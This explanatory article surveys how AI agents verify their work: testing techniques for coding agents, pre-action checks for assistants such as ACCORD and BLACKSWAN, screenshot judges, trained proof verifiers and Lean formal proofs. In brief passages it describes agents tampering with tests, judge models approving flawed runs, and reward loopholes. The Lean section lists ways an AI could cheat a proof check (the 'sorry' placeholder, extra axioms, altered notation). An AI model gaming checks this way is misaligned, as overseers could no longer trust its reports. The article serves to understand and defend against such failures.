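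Anthropic's Claude Code team relies heavily on such checks because Claude writes and reviews about 90% of its code. Osmani recommends starting with end-to-end tests, because they are hard to pass with faulty code, followed by property-based and differential tests. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes how team members chain commands that look for bugs, simplify the changes and verify them. An Anthropic course also advises users to save a test before the agent starts on a fix and to block the agent from editing it, which guards against the tampering discussed in a later section. The course says that passing such a test proves the bug is gone. That claim is too strong because the test itself may be wrong, and blocking edits to the leave test, for example, would only preserve the wrong answer.

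### Naming a technique is not enough

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu tested whether users can get these benefits by adding an instruction such as "use property-based testing" to a prompt. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, from its published specification. Luu compared 26 versions of the prompt. In most, he named a testing technique, a testing library or a tool for formal proof. In one he wrote "make no mistakes", and in another he didn't mention testing. He ran each version 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a much higher setting, and counted an implementation as correct if it passed every hidden test.

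No prompt did much better than the others, and the one that didn't mention testing scored well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, which Luu attributes to chance. When told to use a technique, the agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway or used the technique superficially.

The tests often used inputs that could not reveal the likely mistakes. Zstd can split compressed data into four streams, which a decoder has to put back in the right order. Some agents tested this with four identical streams. A decoder that swaps the second and third streams passes that test, because swapping identical streams changes nothing. Parts of the format also require reading bits in reverse order, and agents tested this with palindromes, which are the same in both directions.

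A proper mutation test would have found both gaps. If a tool swapped two streams in the decoder and the test still passed, the agent would know that it needed four different streams. But when Luu told agents to use mutation testing, they rarely did. They mostly wrote ordinary tests and changed a few things in the code.

Of 160 runs, 135 included something resembling differential testing, but no agent wrote two full implementations. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, the agents had written the same thing twice, with the same bug in both versions, so the comparison predictably missed it.

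The agents that tried fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, mostly sent random bytes. The decoder rejected nearly all of them as invalid, so the tests kept running the same few lines of code. In 10 of the 160 runs, the agent generated random inputs with a valid structure, and it found real bugs in about half of those runs.

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test before the code that should pass it. Asking agents to work this way doubled the number of tests but gave worse results than giving no instructions about testing. It also isn't easy to get an agent to follow the method. According to *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, agents often write the code before the tests, or never confirm that the test fails first.

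Luu also wrote short instructions, based on personal experience of testing, that told the agent to list likely mistakes before starting and to choose examples where a right and a wrong reading give different results. This version had the highest score, though the differences near the top are small enough to be chance. Even with these instructions, one agent identified the reversed bits as a risk, worked out the correct behaviour separately and audited its code, but then tested it with a palindrome, which is the same when reversed, and got it wrong.

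This experiment covers mainly one task and one model, and Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking. Some results have already changed with a newer model. In Luu's *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, agents at medium effort implemented Zstd correctly more than 99% of the time, for about $1 instead of $3.50. Agents told to use fuzzing now generated structured inputs and found non-trivial bugs, but Zstd has become too easy to show whether this fuzzing improves the final program. On a harder task, implementing the email protocol IMAP, some testing instructions led to somewhat better results than the plain prompt but also cost more.

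### The limits of tests that people wrote

Most of these studies treat human-written tests as the standard of correctness, but those tests have gaps too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used stricter tests to recheck patches that had counted as solutions on a popular coding benchmark, and found that one in five was wrong. Human-written tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI notes that developers write them to confirm one particular change, so a patch that solves the same problem differently may fail.

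METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the tests with the judgment of the people who maintain the software. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. To measure how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these.

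After adjusting for that, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The agents' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so current ones may do better. The agents also had no chance to revise and resubmit their patches after criticism, as human contributors usually can.

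Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of the program's behaviour would not measure. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they passed every test.

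## Assistants that test an action before carrying it out

A coding agent can test a program by running it and discard it if it fails. An assistant that works with someone's email, calendar and payment accounts often can't test its work this way, because a payment takes effect as soon as the assistant sends it. It has to check first, using only actions that change nothing, such as searching the inbox or opening a calendar entry. Researchers call an action that changes something a "write" and a read-only action used for checking a "probe". *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility as one of five constraints on agents that act through robots. Only three of the 64 benchmarks it examines explicitly test whether an agent can verify the outcome of its actions.

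Read-only checks can all pass when the action is wrong. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "split last night's dinner bill among the attendees". The assistant looks up the bill and takes the names from the event invitation. Suppose the bill is $120 and the invitation lists four people, so the assistant prepares to charge each person $30. It can confirm the total, the names and the division. But one guest had cancelled by message, so the other three owe $40 each. If the assistant asks what must be true for the charges to be right, it will probably go back to the bill and the invitation. It is more likely to read the messages if it asks how the charges could be wrong.

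### ACCORD: looking for support

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds a second agent, called the grounding agent, which holds back each write the main agent proposes. The grounding agent lists the requirements in the user's instruction, looks for evidence in what the main agent has already seen, and probes for anything missing. It then approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the main agent gets a note on what to look up, without the grounding agent's opinion, and tries again. If the grounding agent can't tell whether an action is correct, its instructions are to "default to APPROVE".

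Those instructions also include an example about a dinner bill. The user wants to split $120 with three friends, and the agent is about to send $50. The grounding agent divides 120 by 4, gets 30 and rejects the payment. It catches the error by arithmetic alone, without looking at any of the user's data.

The test environment was AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps containing the messages, orders and accounts of fictitious users. A task counts as complete only if the final state of the apps passes all of the task's tests, so an unwanted extra change can also make the agent fail. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini and attributed 11 mainly to information the agent had never looked up and 10 to information it had seen and ignored. In one run, the agent had to delete a payment card from every app, but it deleted the card from one and never looked in the others.

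With ACCORD, GPT-5-mini completed 62.6% of AppWorld's harder "challenge" tasks, up from 42.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 84.2%, up from 73.4%. But GPT-5-mini reached 60.4% without a grounding agent, using only extra instructions to explore the apps and to inspect content instead of guessing it. The check before each write therefore added only about two points on the challenge tasks, and six on the normal ones. Self-Refine, the self-feedback method from the section on puzzles, lowered the challenge score to 40.1% when the agent used it to revise each write. The model often rejected good actions because of false assumptions about the apps.

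### BLACKSWAN: looking for a refutation

Oh and colleagues call their method BLACKSWAN, after the philosopher Karl Popper's point that any number of white swans cannot prove that all swans are white, while one black swan can refute it. The same model carries out every stage:

1. The agent proposes its next action as a piece of code. Code that only reads runs immediately, but the agent holds back any code that would change something.
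2. It predicts what this action alone should accomplish.
3. It lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong. Each suspicion has to concern something in the code or the task, and a lookup has to be able to settle it.
4. With the list now fixed, the agent probes the apps and gives each suspicion a verdict. It can confirm or dismiss a suspicion, or defer it if no available evidence would settle it.
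5. If it has confirmed any suspicion, it rewrites the action in light of the evidence and checks the new version in the same way. Otherwise the action runs.

The prompt for the third stage suggests problems to look for. The action may affect the wrong objects or only some of the right ones, use a wrong value, or leave out something the user asked for. Something already in the apps, such as an old item in a shopping cart, may also change the action's effect. In the dinner example, the agent might suspect that someone on the invitation didn't come, and then search the messages to check.

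A suspect action can still run under this procedure. After three rewrites at the same step, the agent executes the latest version even if it has just confirmed a suspicion about that version.

The agent finalizes its list of doubts before gathering evidence so that the evidence doesn't influence which doubts it raises. According to Oh and colleagues, a model that raises and checks doubts at the same time tends to choose ones that look easy to resolve. A fixed list also makes it harder to drop an awkward doubt, because every item needs a verdict. Scientists preregister studies for similar reasons, writing down their hypotheses before they collect data.

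One AppWorld task shows how the two methods differ. The user has phone alarms for work meetings, and the agent should disable the alarms for meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. With both methods, the agent searched the inbox for "cancel meeting", found cancellations from Stacy and Kristin, and proposed deleting Stacy's alarm. Both checks caught this first mistake, since the user had asked the agent to disable the alarms, not delete them.

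The agent using ACCORD then disabled the two alarms and proposed to finish. Its grounding agent searched for "cancel", found no other cancelled work meeting and approved. The agent using BLACKSWAN suspected that someone might have cancelled without using the word "cancel", so it searched for phrases such as "reschedule" and "cannot make". It found an email from Stephen with the subject "Skip this time?" and the text "Cannot make it." It then disabled all three alarms.

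In another task, the user asked whether they had recently returned a crescent wrench. The agent found no return with those words in the product name and proposed to answer no. ACCORD's grounding agent found a returned "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench", noted that its name didn't contain "crescent", took this as support for the answer and approved it. With BLACKSWAN, the agent suspected that the item was a crescent wrench under another name, looked it up in the shop's catalogue and found that it was. Oh and colleagues picked these two cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

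### Results with and without thinking

Oh and colleagues compared the methods using Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that can either reason at length before answering (its thinking mode) or answer directly. ACCORD had no public code, so they reimplemented it from the paper, filling in details the paper left open. ReAct, the ordinary agent without a check, carries out each action as soon as it proposes it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

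| Method | Normal tasks, thinking on | Normal tasks, thinking off | Challenge tasks, thinking on | Challenge tasks, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.4 | 70.0 | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| ACCORD, reimplemented | 79.4 | 76.2 | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| BLACKSWAN | 88.3 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 81.5 |

On the challenge tasks, BLACKSWAN without thinking scored far higher than either of the other methods with thinking. Thinking added about ten points to ReAct's score on these tasks but only three to BLACKSWAN's.

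The table exaggerates BLACKSWAN's lead over ACCORD because every agent in it had only one worked example of a task in its prompt. With three examples, the reimplemented ACCORD scored 71.9% on the challenge tasks with thinking and 69.3% without, while BLACKSWAN's score, measured without thinking, hardly changed with the number of examples. BLACKSWAN's lead therefore falls from 21 points to 13 over ACCORD with thinking, and from 27 to 12 over ACCORD without it. With three examples and thinking, the reimplementation slightly beat the 69.8% that Jiang and colleagues had reported for the same model, so it is probably a fair substitute on these tasks. On the normal tasks, it fell about four points short of their figure.

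The reimplemented grounding agent could make only five rounds of observations per check, whereas BLACKSWAN allowed up to 50 probes. The five-round limit probably made little difference, because the agent reached it in only 9 of 2,916 checks in one full run on the challenge tasks.

BLACKSWAN also raised the scores of the three other models in the main comparison, though each was tested in only one run. On the challenge tasks, the small Qwen3-4B rose from 12.2% to 27.6%, MiniMax M2.7 from 53.0% to 73.9%, and GLM-5.3-Flash from 77.5% to 83.5%. ACCORD raised MiniMax's score but slightly lowered the other two. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, BLACKSWAN raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

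### Refutation and writing the doubts down

BLACKSWAN and ACCORD differ in more than the direction of the search. For example, an agent using BLACKSWAN has to match the words of the task to the functions of each app. To separate the effects, Oh and colleagues varied two features of BLACKSWAN. The agent asked either how the action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right, and it either listed its answers before testing or came up with them as it went along. The table shows the percentage of challenge tasks completed with thinking turned off.

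| Question | List written down first | No written list |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| What has to hold? | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for a refutation added 5.6 points if the agent wrote down its suspicions first, but otherwise made almost no difference. A model given only a general instruction to be critical can apparently still choose doubts that are easy to dismiss. This may partly explain why telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs in patches, without running anything, lowered its confidence in good and bad patches alike.

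The 5.6-point difference is not conclusive, because BLACKSWAN's score in the main comparison varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Even the weakest version scored 72.6%, compared with 48.0% for ReAct, so most of the improvement over an unchecked agent seems to come from features that all four versions share, such as pausing before each write and probing the apps. Combining refutation with a written list adds about nine points.

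The two methods also handle limited evidence differently. ACCORD's grounding agent approves an action unless it finds a reason to stop it, so it can approve after looking at very little. In 53% of the tasks that failed under ACCORD, none of the lookups made during checks reached the app where the error was, compared with 11% under BLACKSWAN. ACCORD rejected 8.4% of the actions it checked, and BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4%. Some of BLACKSWAN's rejections were presumably false alarms, but a false alarm before a write only requires another draft, while wrongly approving an action may send money to the wrong person.

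### Costs, omissions and ambiguous requests

This checking is expensive. On Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-4B and MiniMax, BLACKSWAN completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many challenge tasks as ReAct with thinking, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost, depending on the model and on whether the cost includes the text the model reads or only the text it writes. At a common list price, a challenge task on Qwen3.5-27B with thinking cost about 45 cents with BLACKSWAN, 13 cents with ACCORD and 5 cents with ReAct. These prices ignore the discounts that providers often give for repeated input. The gain for the money was smallest on GLM, where BLACKSWAN completed only 8% more tasks for nearly nine times the price. ReAct could attempt a task about nine times for the same money, but retrying doesn't help if the first attempt has already sent a payment to the wrong person.

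The most common remaining error was failing to make a change that the task required. A check on proposed writes can hardly catch this, because the agent never proposes the missing write. Oh and colleagues therefore ask which part of the task is still undone when the agent proposes to finish. In the comparison with thinking, BLACKSWAN left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 challenge tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. BLACKSWAN objected to finishing in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD's objections to finishing were not a useful warning, since they occurred in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones. Still, about four in five of BLACKSWAN's failed tasks ended without any objection to finishing.

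Probes can also return false information. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* covers this problem and includes an instruction for agents to search again for independent counterevidence when a result conflicts with their existing knowledge.

Even accurate probes can't settle what an ambiguous instruction means. Suppose one guest came only for dessert. The messages may show when that guest arrived, but not whether the user wants the guest to pay a full share. BLACKSWAN's instructions tell the agent to defer a suspicion based only on another reading of the user's words. A deferred suspicion doesn't stop the action, so the agent may go ahead on the wrong reading. Oh and colleagues also warn that the same doubt may return with each new draft and add to the cost. They suggest treating a recurring doubt as a sign that the agent should ask the user.

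### Judging a run from screenshots

Writing down what to look for before seeing the evidence also helps models that judge a finished run. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave models the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 runs by agents using websites and desktop software. The models had to decide whether each run had succeeded, and the correct verdicts came from scripts with access to the final state.

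In one run, the agent had to add the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. It searched for phone cases and added one without sorting by price or opening the product page. The judge could see all of this but still credited the agent with finding the cheapest opaque case. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve flawed behaviour "agreement bias". It appeared in all the model families they tested, including when the judge and the agent came from different families, so a model's preference for its own work can't fully explain it.

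Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the same judge barely helped. On web tasks, the judge detected 47% of failures with a single verdict and 48% with a vote. The most common verdict on a failed run was often wrong. Detection rose to 55% with thinking and to 53% with human-written instructions for this kind of task.

The remedy, self-grounded verification, raised it to 71%. The model first gets only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what doing the task well would normally involve, such as sorting the results by price. It then uses this description to judge the run. The table gives results for four of the 14 model settings, with web and desktop tasks combined.

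| Judge | Failures detected, usual method (%) | Failures detected, criteria first (%) | Successes accepted, usual method (%) | Successes accepted, criteria first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 65 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 78 | 90 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 87 | 86 | 85 |

Detection improved in all 14 settings, by 8 to 25 points. The order of the steps seems to matter, as it did for BLACKSWAN. Andrade and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that results got worse when a model wrote the criteria and judged the run in a single step, because it tended to fit the criteria to the run it was judging. Unlike BLACKSWAN, this method gathers no new evidence. Many of the remaining mistakes came from misreading the screenshots.

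A judge that gathers its own evidence is still open to suggestion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools for inspecting the agent's work, then added a false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts as a result.

Judges that write criteria first are also stricter, and some of their extra rejections are debatable. Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest product and buys the first search result, which happens to be the cheapest. The benchmark's script passes the run, while the stricter judge rejects it because the agent never compared prices. The rejection is a false alarm if the specification covers only the purchase, but a user who wants an assistant they can rely on every week might agree with the judge.

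Andrade and colleagues also let a judge review the work when the agent said it was finished, and send it back with feedback. The usual judge raised the agent's success rate on web tasks only from 45% to 46%. The judge that wrote criteria first raised it to 54%, with 2.2 times as much text as the agent used alone. This judge wrongly sent back successful work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent then spoiled it on only 0.8%. In the phone-case task, the agent could act on the feedback by removing the wrong case from the cart and sorting by price, but the feedback would have come too late if the agent had already paid.

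## Mathematical proofs: a trained model as referee and a proof-checking program

A wrong proof does no harm until somebody relies on it, so a system that writes proofs can check and rewrite its work as often as its budget allows, unlike an assistant about to send a payment. Proofs can also be checked in two unusually strong ways. A referee can look for steps that don't follow, and researchers have trained language models to do this much better than the models of 2023 marked their own puzzle answers. Alternatively, the author can write the proof in a formal language so that a program can check every step.

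### Training a model to find flaws

Reasoning models are usually trained by rewarding them for matching a known answer. This doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof, and it also rewards a model that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often approved proofs with obvious flaws. They set out to train a model to judge complete proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, without a reference solution.

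They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. Another model, the verifier, learned by reinforcement to describe a proof's flaws and then score it. If the mathematicians' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward was

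$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

This reward has a loophole because it doesn't depend on which flaws the verifier describes. If a proof divides by zero in line 3, a verifier that objects to a valid step in line 10 and scores the proof 0 still gets the full reward.

To discourage the verifier from inventing flaws, Shao and colleagues added second-order verification. Mathematicians scored the verifier's reports on whether the flaws it described were real and justified the score it gave the proof, and a second verifier learned to score reports the same way. The researchers then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second's score. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the reports, as scored by the second verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the first verifier was trained to satisfy the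 second, part of the rise may come from reports that score higher without being more accurate.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians' labels with an automatic procedure. The verifier reviewed each proof many times, and whenever a review reported a flaw, a vote among several reviews of that report decided whether the flaw was real. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or 1 if no review had found a real flaw. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and they report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

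### Rewarding a model for judging its own proof accurately

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a generator, the model that writes the proofs. Before any training in self-assessment, the generator could correct flaws that the verifier pointed out. But when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to mark the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

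They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. Each response had to contain a proof and an assessment in the verifier's format, and it earned

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the generator's own score came to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the quality of the self-assessment. The table shows the most that a response can earn.

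| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for the same proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator with a wrong proof gets a higher reward for admitting the error than for claiming the proof is correct, and a much higher one for finding and fixing the error before it answers.

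The reward depends on the verifier's score, though, not on whether the proof is correct. If the verifier misses a flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that correctly scores it 0 earns at most 0.76, while one that scores it 1 can earn 1. So the training teaches the generator to match the verifier's scores, including the mistaken ones.

### Competition results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the finished model repeatedly reviewed and revised its proofs. It wrote 64 proofs of a problem and reviewed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight of its reviews, preferably ones that reported flaws, and wrote a revised proof from each pair. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 reviews, for up to 16 rounds. The same model wrote and reviewed the proofs, so this was self-assessment throughout.

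| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematicians |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematicians |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points | Mathematicians |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's Gemini Deep Think on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | Mathematicians |
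| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model's own verifier |
| 31 problems considered for IMO 2024 | Better scores with more rounds of revision | The model's own verifier |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The last two rows are much weaker evidence because the generator, unlike the systems it was compared with, had been trained to get high scores from the verifier that graded it.

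Shao and colleagues also report that when the model failed to solve a contest problem fully, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lacked this ability on puzzles. But the model fell short of a full solution on only four problems across the three contests, so the sample is tiny.

The model needed no answer key or human help when it worked on a new problem, but people set its standards. Shao and colleagues wrote the scoring rules, and mathematicians scored the first proofs and the first reviews.

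### Rejecting a proof on one objection

Requiring a proof to pass all 64 reviews is an example of pessimistic verification, as described in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The model reviews a proof several times and rejects it if any review finds a flaw. In the paper's tests, a majority vote barely improved on a single review, because most reviews can miss the same subtle mistake.

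Suppose each review misses a certain flaw with probability 0.6, and the reviews are independent. The chance that eight reviews all miss it is

$$0.6^8\approx0.017,$$

or 1.7%. If rejection required a majority of the eight, the proof would fail only 17% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a single review.

False alarms also add up over repeated reviews. If each review wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time, $0.95^8$, or 66%, of correct proofs would pass all eight reviews, and only 4% would pass 64. Second-order verification helps by checking each objection before it counts. If that cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, 92% of correct proofs would pass eight reviews.

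It does not help with flaws that no review reports, and these make the 1.7% estimate too low. Suppose the model can never detect 10% of flaws, however many times it reviews a proof, and misses each of the others 56% of the time. A single review still misses about 60% of flaws, but eight reviews together miss 11% instead of 1.7%. Correlation does help correct proofs, because more than 66% of them pass if the reviews tend to raise the same false alarms about the same proofs.

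Huang and colleagues got their best results by varying how much of the proof each review covers. In progressive verification, the model reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a flaw. They tested this on 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. With a single review, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct proofs and rejected about 68% of the flawed ones (the second figure is implied by their published scores). With up to seven reviews, it accepted 86% of the correct proofs and rejected 84% of the flawed ones.

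At most three of those seven reviews cover any given line. Three independent reviews, each as good as the first, would have missed only about 3% of the flawed proofs, but the model missed 16%. A likely reason is that the reviews tend to miss the same errors, although short proofs may have had fewer reviews.

Some of the apparent false alarms were justified. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had marked as correct. Nine contained a critical error that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and the objections to the other two were groundless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were groundless. So the rule suits a strong reviewer, but with a weak one it would produce more invented objections like those GPT-4 raised against correct graph colourings.

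Pessimistic review can also guide the writing of proofs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points on IMO 2025 when it answered directly, 17 when it revised its proofs after up to 12 repeated reviews, and 22 with progressive reviews. Progressive review used nearly eight times as much text as answering directly. Each score comes from a single run on six problems, so the ranking of the two review methods could be chance.

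### Reviewing solutions to open problems

Unlike contest problems, research problems may have no solution or be poorly worded. A website run by Thomas Bloom collects more than a thousand questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary prose, and its built-in verifier, a language model, passed 212 of its solutions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how mathematicians judged those solutions. Twelve were too ambiguous to mark, and the table covers the other 200.

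| Mathematicians' verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the solutions that passed were therefore wrong. The verifier still caught 78% of the wrong solutions, if all 488 responses that it rejected were wrong. But so few attempts were correct that the 22% of wrong ones it missed outnumbered them, as in the first section's example of a harder task.

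The 13 successes were also modest. In five cases Aletheia found that somebody had already published a solution, and in three it rediscovered a published one. The other five seemed to be new, but three solved only part of a problem, and Feng and colleagues judged that none would make a research paper by itself. Their count of new solutions was once nine but fell as experts searched the literature. A later survey, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), credits the study with four open problems solved autonomously.

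### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Here are two very small theorems:

```lean
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
example (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by rfl
```

In each line, the equation before `:=` is the statement, and `by rfl` is its proof. In the second line, `(n : Nat)` means that `n` can be any natural number. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean computes both sides from the definitions of the numbers and of addition, and accepts the proof because the results are the same. The second theorem covers every natural number, whereas a test of a program covers only the inputs that somebody chose. If someone claims that 1 is different from 1 and has Lean check this by calculation, Lean reports an error because the claim is false.

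Longer proofs consist of many such steps, which Lean checks with a program called the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. It checks the finished steps in the same way whether a person, a search program or ten thousand agents produced the proof, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the result.

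Lean is close to the sound verifier described in the first section. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's definitions and axioms (the basic assumptions of its logic). The kernel can still reject a proof with a correct idea if it omits a detail that a human reader would fill in.

An AI system with a strong incentive to get a proof accepted might cheat. It could assume the theorem as an extra axiom, use `sorry` (a placeholder that marks a missing proof), or change the notation so that the theorem looks the same but is easier to prove. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with every definition it relies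 on unchanged, and uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, comparator also checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

Trusting a proof checked in Lean still means assuming that Lean's logic is consistent, that the tools work, and that no bug affects all the kernels at once. The risk is small, but *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind project that collects research problems written in Lean, mentions an exploitable kernel bug that has since been fixed.

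### From AlphaProof to Navier–Stokes

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO together with a geometry program, used Lean during its search for proofs. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, AlphaProof's neural network suggests a next step toward proving what remains. Lean carries out the step and returns what is still left to prove. The system explores many sequences of steps, much as a chess program explores moves. If a step splits the goal into several parts, AlphaProof works first on the part that looks hardest, because the proof needs all of them.

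AlphaProof first learned to imitate human-written Lean proofs, then practised on a large set of problems that a program had translated into Lean. A bad translation of a practice problem does limited harm, because Lean can still check a proof of the translated statement.

General-purpose models now use Lean in a similar way. *Formal Conjectures* reports a test on 100 statements, mostly known theorems and simple facts about definitions. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% when it had to write the whole proof without running anything, and 68.0% when it could use Lean and other tools. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 26.5% to 62.0%. The tool results are from a single run, and some of the improvement may come from being able to search files. Still, the gains are far larger than those from running code on school maths problems in 2023, probably because Lean reports every faulty step, not only crashes.

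A successor, AlphaProof Nexus, combines a language model with AlphaProof. According to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), it solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it worked on (under 3%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Because Lean rejects failed proofs, mathematicians didn't have to read through a hundred plausible wrong proofs to find the correct ones, as they did with Aletheia.

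In September 2026, Lean checked a proof of a far more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents took about 88 hours to find a proof that it can. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

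Those 17 hours are a striking change. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing formal proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. Feng and colleagues relied on a language-based verifier partly because only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean and a prover can't easily use the rest. Agents are now filling such gaps. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote an 8,513-line Lean proof of the results that grew out of one of Aletheia's Erdős solutions.

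### A correct proof of the wrong statement

If Aletheia had written all its solutions in Lean, Lean's kernel would have rejected the 137 flawed ones but could still have accepted the 50 that answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but, as the Lean Language Reference warns, not that the statement is the intended one.

It is easy to write a statement that means something unexpected. Lean accepts this theorem:

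```lean
example : 3 - 5 = 0 := by rfl
```

By default, Lean treats these numbers as natural numbers, which have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. Someone who translates a problem about differences without knowing this may state a different problem.

*Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 statements, and its contributors have corrected 291 mistranslations. One concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as $3x+5$. The Lean definition required the coefficient of $x^i$ to be odd for every natural number $i$. But every coefficient beyond a polynomial's highest power is 0, which is even, as with the coefficient of $x^2$ in $3x+5$. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true simply because there were none. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the highest power to be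 odd.

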